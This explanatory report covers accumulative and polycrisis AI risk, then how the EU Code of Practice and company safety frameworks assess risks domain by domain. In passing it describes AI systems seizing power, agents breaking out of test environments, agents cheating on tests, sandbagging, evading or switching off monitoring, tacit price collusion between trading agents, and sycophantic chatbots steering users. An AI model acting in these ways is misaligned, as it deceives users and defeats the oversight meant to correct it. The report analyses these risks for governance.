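Some researchers argue that harms from AI could build on one another until society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Over the same few years, for example, AI could make cyber attacks cheaper, fill the news with convincing fakes and put people out of work. Company records can show how faster coding affects software releases, but not what these harms would together do to a country.

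### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two kinds of path to such an outcome. On the decisive path, one extremely advanced AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. The standard example is an imaginary system that takes over the world's resources because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. The accumulative path needs no such system. The argument for it has four premises:

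1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions, each affecting only some parts of society.
2. The disruptions interact, spreading between connected systems such as markets and elections and amplifying one another.
3. Society loses resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, so each new disruption is harder to put right.
4. A triggering event then causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

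Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 (a figure that isn't meant as a forecast), fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has damaged trust in governments. An AI-driven cyber attack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

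The first premise is the easiest to accept, and the last needs the most support. But even if the last is false, the other three could produce a very bad decade, and Kasirzadeh suggests that her argument also applies to catastrophes that are not existential. She objects that separate frameworks for social and existential risks leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to suggest that many people in AI safety debates think too narrowly about what could cause an existential threat.

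### The polycrisis argument

Bales (2025) makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. The paper claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do in isolation, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The second claim describes an interaction effect on the additive scale.

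Bales doesn't try to list every pair of harms that could interact. He concentrates on harms that weaken society's capacity to deal with problems in general:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Frequent AI incidents can use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health system.
- Rich people who can buy protection from the harms have less reason to do anything about them.
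- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

If harms interact mainly through society's capacity to respond, their interactions are easier to study. With ten harms, there are 90 possible effects of one harm on another, but researchers would need to examine only how each harm affects that capacity and how losing it affects each harm, which makes 20 effects.

Bales sees three ways in which a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or nations could gain lasting control. People could hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can't take them back. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. He calls these paths speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate. His argument supports that claim, but he gives no probability, so a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend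 on the problem.

### What daily use might add up to

Li, Jiang and Liu (October 2026) applied the idea to everyday use of AI in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. A chatbot might give someone a hundred acceptable replies about a family quarrel and still, over several months, make it harder for that person to see the other side.

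Research on social media shows that feedback can change behaviour gradually. One study found that users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later. Another found that social media use was linked to higher momentary well-being in some adolescents and lower in others, a difference that an average would hide.

There is less evidence about chatbots. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social interactions. A four-week trial assigned people different types of chatbot and conversation, and found no significant effects from either. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

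Li and colleagues also propose a feedback loop in which flattery brings users back, they disclose more about themselves, and the system uses this information to steer them. They present this as a hypothesis and say that existing studies don't establish the whole loop. Even if the loop exists, it would show only that small harms can build up in individual users, not that they can cause a society to collapse.

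### Losses that coincide and losses that cause one another

People who warn of accumulating harms often don't distinguish the claim that several harms will happen at the same time from the claim that one harm will make another more likely. Suppose two losses of 100 each are possible, and each has a 10% probability.

| | Neither occurs | Only one occurs | Both occur | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
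| The losses are independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 20 |
| The losses always occur together | 90% | 0% | 10% | 20 |
| The first loss raises the probability of the second to 50% | 81% | 14% | 5% | 24 |

If the losses always occur together, the expected total is still 20, but the double loss is ten times as likely as with independent losses. If the first loss helps to cause the second, the second becomes more likely overall:

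0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%.

The expected total is then 10 + 14 = 24.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that when many services rely on the same model, their failures may be correlated. If every clinic in a country uses an assistant built on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. Using several equally reliable models wouldn't reduce the average number of faulty assistants, but it would make a nationwide failure less likely.

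Whether losses coincide matters most when society can absorb only a limited amount. If it can cope with a loss of 150 but not 200, complete dependence between the two losses raises the chance of a breakdown from 1% to 10%. The breakdown may then cause damage beyond those losses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes the sum of individual harms from a collective failure of social or institutional functions. For a small example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) mentions AI agents overwhelming the systems through which the public submits comments to institutions. Each comment may be harmless, but together they could stop officials from reading any.

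Bales says that interactions between the harms increase the total damage. Coincidence alone would not do this, but causation would, and so would a weaker capacity to respond. If the second loss is 200 instead of 100 whenever it follows the first, the expected total in the causal example rises from 24 to 29.

The two claims also have different implications for prevention. Preventing only the first loss saves 10 on average if both losses have a common cause, but 14 if the first helps to cause the second. Records showing that two harms tend to occur together aren't enough to determine which claim is true.

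### Can repair keep up?

The most obvious objection is that societies adapt. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after a severe global disruption. For a claim of permanent catastrophe, they want separate evidence that harm would spread widely, that intervention would fail, and that recovery would fail, because evidence for one of these steps doesn't support the others.

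Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence of permanent collapse. Connections between countries also let them send one another help, including vaccines.

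Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast society repairs it. Suppose society's capacity to cope starts at its maximum of 100, and each year society restores an amount equal to 10% of what it had at the start of the year. If AI-related harms destroy 9 points a year, repair keeps up. If they destroy 12, then after n years

capacity = 120 − 20 × 1.1ⁿ.

Capacity would fall to 98 points after one year, 68 after ten, and zero before the end of the nineteenth. The decline speeds up because a weaker society repairs less. A shock that requires 70 points of capacity to survive would be manageable at first but fatal after ten years.

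These invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Losing 12 points a year instead of 9 leads to collapse instead of stability, but a society that learned to restore 13% a year could withstand the larger loss. Nobody has measured any of these rates. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience against AI risks, such as media literacy programmes and screening orders for synthetic DNA, as uneven and largely untested. It is therefore too early to assume either that society will adapt in time or that it won't.

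### Offsets, evidence and refutation

Some harms may also reduce others. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. In the two-loss example, if the first loss lowered the probability of the second from 10% to 5%, the expected total would fall to 19.5. Bales sets such effects aside because he is studying scenarios in which things go badly wrong. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show that harmful interactions will outweigh helpful ones.

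Critics can also object that the interactions are asserted more than measured. Bales takes much of his evidence from research on other subjects, such as inequality and unrest, and communities exhausted by repeated disasters. Li and colleagues reply that accumulating harms are hard to measure, and that this difficulty isn't evidence against the risk. They are right, but the difficulty doesn't support the claim that the risk is present.

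Automated systems have amplified a disturbance in at least one well-known case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms entered an unexpected feedback loop and American share prices plunged. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, so the crash supports the premise about amplification but offers little support for the one about lost resilience.

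Perhaps the most serious objection is that such a broad hypothesis is hard to refute. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, has no units of time, and doesn't specify where the critical threshold lies. Someone could therefore take a bad decade as confirmation and still dismiss a good one as a temporary recovery. In reply to the complaint that her model is too complex, she argues that complexity makes it more realistic and helps people decide what to monitor, but neither benefit makes it testable.

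A better reply is to test the premises one at a time. If AI-related unemployment reduces resilience, regions that lose more jobs to AI should take longer than similar regions to recover from floods or cyber attacks. If they recover just as fast, that would be evidence against the third premise, at least for that kind of harm. Such a test couldn't rule out an eventual collapse, but it could strengthen or weaken the case for expecting one.

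### Five ways to model the interactions

A causal-loop diagram shows how a change in one thing affects others and whether those effects feed back to the first. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) explains the two basic types of loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies an initial change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. In a reinforcing loop, for example, false health rumours may reduce trust in a clinic, so fewer patients ask its nurse whether a rumour is true, and more rumours persist. If the clinic publicly corrects each rumour, it adds a balancing loop.

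These diagrams can help people find overlooked effects. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, traces how the industry's use of water and land can leave ecosystems less able to absorb later shocks. But a diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is, so readers can't use it to distinguish a society that loses 9 points a year from one that loses 12.

Network maps show which systems or risks depend on which others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet failures, which then cause more power cuts. A map can include this loop, unlike the Bayesian networks used to model cyber crime. The pathways that Wisakanto and colleagues trace from capabilities to harms can also mark points where the risk may grow. When experts draw the links from judgement, though, the map records their beliefs about the connections without testing them.

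An agent-based simulation gives many simulated people, companies or AI systems rules of behaviour and calculates what happens when they interact. Researchers can use it to test combinations of events that would be dangerous or impossible to test in reality, such as a cyber attack during a bank run. The results depend on the rules, and a simulation can produce a realistic-looking crash even when its rules are wrong.

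In structured expert elicitation, an interviewer asks experts about each link separately. An expert might put the chance of a damaging rumour at 10% normally and 50% after a cyber attack. The interviewer should also ask what the chance would be if someone prevented the attack, because the same hostile government might be behind both the rumour and the attack. The answers are still opinions, as they were in the cyber risk models, which used the same method.

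The remaining method is to track indicators over time. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) develops measurable indicators of how companies affect society's resilience to risks from AI agents. It treats the wide reach of a company's products as a source of vulnerability because more people are exposed. Recovery time may be another useful indicator, because some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Kasirzadeh proposes that oversight bodies in different sectors share such data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

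### Trading agents in a smart grid

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies several of these ideas to a smart grid, an electricity network in which software coordinates supply and demand. In its scenario, AI agents trade power for households, companies and groups of small producers. Two patterns could develop without anyone planning them.

One such harm is herding. For example, a weather forecast prompts some agents to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Other agents see the rise and buy too. Trade news then reports the trend, which attracts more buyers, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generation. The price may then suddenly crash.

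The other is tacit collusion. One company's agent tries a higher price, and a competitor's agent learns that it earns more by matching the increase than by undercutting it. The first agent keeps the higher price because it is profitable. Customers pay as if the companies had agreed to fix prices.

Darius and colleagues argue that the two patterns could amplify each other. Herding pushes prices up, which lets the pricing agents raise them further, and those increases strengthen the signal the herd follows.

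Herding and tacit collusion each have some evidence on their own. Darius and colleagues cite research that found herding in energy markets during crises such as Covid. They also cite Paudel and Das's simulation of competing charging stations for electric vehicles, which gave values of 0.14 to 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, and they interpret these values as moderate collusion. Neither study tested the two patterns together, and the smart-grid scenario is an exploration of what might happen, without a measured interaction.

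Researchers could measure the interaction with an agent-based simulation, running the same market with neither pattern, with each alone and with both. For the result to be credible, they would also have to show that the simulation reproduces real price movements they hadn't used to build it.

Models of society as a whole are much harder to validate. Engineers can compare a model of cascading power failures with past blackouts, but there is no record of societies that collapsed under accumulated AI harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data and controlled experiments, and that nobody yet knows which early warning signals would be reliable. Electricity markets are a practical place to begin testing such models, because they record prices continuously and have had enough crises to show whether a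 model's warnings would have come in time.

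## How the EU Code of Practice and company safety frameworks divide up risk

Regulators and companies have to decide which AI models are safe enough to release, even though nobody has yet validated a model of how AI harms combine across a society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the main guide to that decision in the European Union. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. Twelve AI companies have also published safety frameworks, policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions to take when a model reaches them.

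### Who has to follow the Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models on the market, whose harms could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (floating-point operations). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the independent experts who drafted it. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years.

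The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties under the Act. Signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This extension covers o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters gave as examples of models with systemic risk, but not newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

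The Code's duties apply to models, not to the products that other companies build on them, so the Code does not cover the clinic. The clinic's decision to let the assistant send replies without a nurse matters only as far as the model's provider could reasonably foresee it.

### Four risks, assessed one at a time

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging |
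| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, mental health and the environment, so it can cover the social impacts that release reports often neglect. But each company decides whether its model poses these risks on a systemic scale.

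The assessment has five main steps:

1. Identify the risks and write scenarios in which each could occur.
2. Evaluate the model, and gather other evidence such as records of past incidents.
3. Model each risk by working out the pathways that could lead to harm.
4. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using levels that the company has defined in advance and a safety margin for errors.

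If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment.

### Whether the Code requires companies to assess combinations

The Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and ten are propensities, such as "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI systems. The other thirteen are affordances and features of the setting, including access to tools and the level of human oversight. The Code defines a source as something that may give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Companies should also consider whether one risk could trigger others.

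Signatories must look beyond single risks and decide whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and they must justify their method. But they model and estimate each risk separately, and the acceptance rules let each company choose how to judge the total. A company might argue that the total risk is acceptable because each individual risk is.

That argument can fail even if the risks don't interact. Suppose a company accepts a 2% yearly probability of catastrophe from each of the four risks and estimates each at 1.5%. If they are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

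1 − 0.985⁴ = 5.9%.

A company can do this calculation after four separate teams finish their work. Interactions are harder to handle because they change the teams' estimates. For example, the loss-of-control team may assume that agents can't leave their test environment, while the cyber team finds that they could break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The acceptance rules also put capabilities first. Companies must define their risk levels in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities. The rules on updates take more account of how capabilities combine with other factors. A company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if a model gets new tools or its propensities change materially, even if the model's capabilities are the same as before.

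### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. The table describes the versions assessed in that paper, which all predate the incidents of summer 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main domains | Biology and chemistry, cyber security, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | The same weapons, cyber security, manipulation, AI research |
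| Levels | High and Critical | Numbered AI Safety Levels | Mostly one critical level per capability |
| What reaching a level triggers | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | The safeguards for that level, with the fourth still undefined | A recommended security level and safeguards the company "may include" |
| Commitment to stop | Halts development at Critical | Pauses training of more capable models if safeguards fall short | Weaker than the other two |

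OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is more specific than most in the industry, which use terms such as "meaningful uplift". A model reaches the threshold if it helps produce an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and the company can keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026 and has since reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons.

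Separate thresholds for each domain can miss a model that is dangerous because it combines two moderate traits. Suppose testers score a model's cyber skill and its tendency to exceed instructions from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 8 for each, and expected damage is proportional to the product of the scores. A model scoring 7 on both crosses neither threshold, but its expected damage is about three times that of a model that crosses one threshold by scoring 8 on cyber skill and 2 on exceeding instructions (49 versus 16).

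Some provisions do connect domains. OpenAI has separate categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, either of which could invalidate its other tests. Google DeepMind's test for instrumental reasoning, which roughly means planning steps such as avoiding oversight in order to reach a goal, also covers whether people can monitor that reasoning. The company recommends strong security for models that are good at AI research, partly because a thief could use them to develop other dangerous capabilities. None of these provisions is a general rule for a model that comes close to several thresholds.

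OpenAI's criteria for including a risk make such a rule less likely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria exclude a harm that grows slowly and could still be reversed, even if it makes society less able to cope with other harms. They also exclude any combination that nobody has learned to measure.

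Frameworks can also miss risk when they compare one company's risk with another's. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that its model would add little risk if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous one without equivalent safeguards. That may be true for each company in turn, but if several companies weaken their safeguards for this reason, the total risk may grow considerably.

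### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Phrases such as "may consider" lower the score. One researcher first assessed each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

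| | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

A company would be most likely to discover dangerous combinations through risk modelling, which is part of identifying risks. Meta scored highest on risk modelling at 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework contains scenarios for each outcome it wants to prevent. xAI's describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues call the only published risk model in any of the frameworks. No company gave a probability or severity for its scenarios.

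The companies did even worse at finding risks outside their existing categories, where none scored above 10%. This is a serious weakness for combinations across domains, because experts in each domain may not think of them in advance. Open-ended testing could reveal some of them, but no company scored above 10% on using the results of such testing in its risk models.

Like the scores for release reports, these marks measure what companies write, not how safe the companies are. A company can also break a promise that earned it a good mark. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The criteria also reflect one group's view of good practice. SaferAI, which led the work on the cyber risk models described earlier, carried out the assessment using a proposal by one of its own researchers. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework,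 which came third with 24%.

The overall mark is the average of the four areas, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This makes the mark better for comparing companies' effort than for estimating how well they protect against risk. A company that identifies a risk perfectly but does nothing to reduce it would get the same credit as one that does both tasks halfway, although only the second has reduced the risk.

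### Deciding which models need the closest scrutiny

The AI Act's computing threshold doesn't measure how a model behaves, so the Commission may need other measures. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published studies by outside experts on two of these. The experts' proposals don't represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmark results into one score for general capability. They use principal component analysis, as Ren and colleagues did to check safety benchmarks. Their example gives

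score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30H + 1.98C − 5.25.

M is the share of correct answers on a broad academic exam, G on difficult science questions, H on hard mathematics and C on programming tasks. The example uses GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as the threshold. The two models below are invented.

| | M | G | H | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round model | 70% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 1.22 |
| Science specialist | 65% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 0.64 |

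Only the all-round model passes the threshold, although the specialist knows much more science and might be more useful to someone planning a biological attack. Hobbhahn and colleagues designed the score to identify general capability, not specialists, and warn that coding tests would be no use for assessing biological skill. They also leave open whether the score is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. They recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months because benchmarks become too easy.

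*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes adding a second trigger for harmful propensities, which would help with models that are less capable overall but unusually willing to assist an attack. But to save money, most models would first take a capability test, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. A weak general model with dangerous biological knowledge could pass this stage and never take the biology test, unless its provider intended it for a high-risk use such as medicine.

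Separate thresholds for capability and propensity also don't test their combination, so the model that scored 7 on both would still pass. Regulators would have to define a joint threshold, and would first need evidence of how the two combine to cause harm.

### The case for separate domains

Dividing risks into separate domains makes it clear who is responsible for each one. Under the Code, a company can make senior executives responsible for managing systemic risks, and those executives can delegate particular areas to other managers. If nobody tested whether a model could help with a cyber attack, it should be easy to find out who was responsible for that test.

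Expertise is another reason to divide up risk. Vanschoren points out that cyber security specialists and biologists should help design the tests in their own fields. A general risk team may not notice that a model has given the wrong laboratory temperature, or may not know whether the mistake matters.

Single thresholds are also easier to enforce. An outsider can check whether a company added the promised safeguards after its model reached a cyber threshold. It is much harder to prove that a company misjudged "overall" risk, especially if the company chose the assessment method itself. A badly designed rule on combinations could therefore make companies less accountable. It could also produce so many warnings that reviewers stop taking them seriously.

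The disadvantage is that nobody may be responsible for assessing how risks combine. Before the July 2026 attack, for instance, it might have been nobody's job to ask what large numbers of skilled agents with a tendency to cheat would do if they couldn't pass a test honestly.

A company can meet the Code's rules on responsibility partly by appointing a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors risk management but doesn't run research or products. This person could be responsible for combinations of risks, but most companies' frameworks don't mention such a role. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described a similar position in detail.

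### Reviews, joint thresholds and safety cases

A company can keep its domain teams and still look for combinations, for example by holding a cross-domain review before each release and whenever a model gets new tools or permissions. The reviewers would read all the results together, identify domains where the model came close to a threshold, and ask what could push it over. They might then order joint tests of the few most worrying combinations. This takes few resources, but the reviewers can easily miss a combination none of them has imagined.

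A company could also make the threshold for one test depend on the result of another. For example, it could require stronger safeguards when a model solves 60% of a set of cyber tasks, but lower that threshold to 40% if the model goes beyond its instructions in more than 1% of runs. An outsider could still check this rule, but it would cover only the pairs of traits the company chose, and the numbers would be guesses until someone tested how those traits interact.

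A safety case is a broader, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the capability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. An overall safety case would have to show that these arguments still hold when the results from every domain are considered together.

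Suppose a company is 90% confident that its model can't carry out a serious cyber attack, and 90% confident that its monitoring would stop one. If the two errors are independent, the probability that both claims are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a model skilled enough to attack may also be skilled enough to evade the monitoring. If monitoring would fail against half of such models, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The company therefore has to test its monitoring against a highly skilled attacker, even if it thinks its current model isn't that skilled.

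A long safety case can still omit a step in its argument, so someone outside the team that wrote it should try to refute it. The Code already requires some of what that reviewer would need. Before release, a company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. That list could include findings from one domain that would undermine a claim in another, such as a model switching off its monitoring during a cyber test. The cyber team would then know that the result also concerns the people responsible for loss of control.
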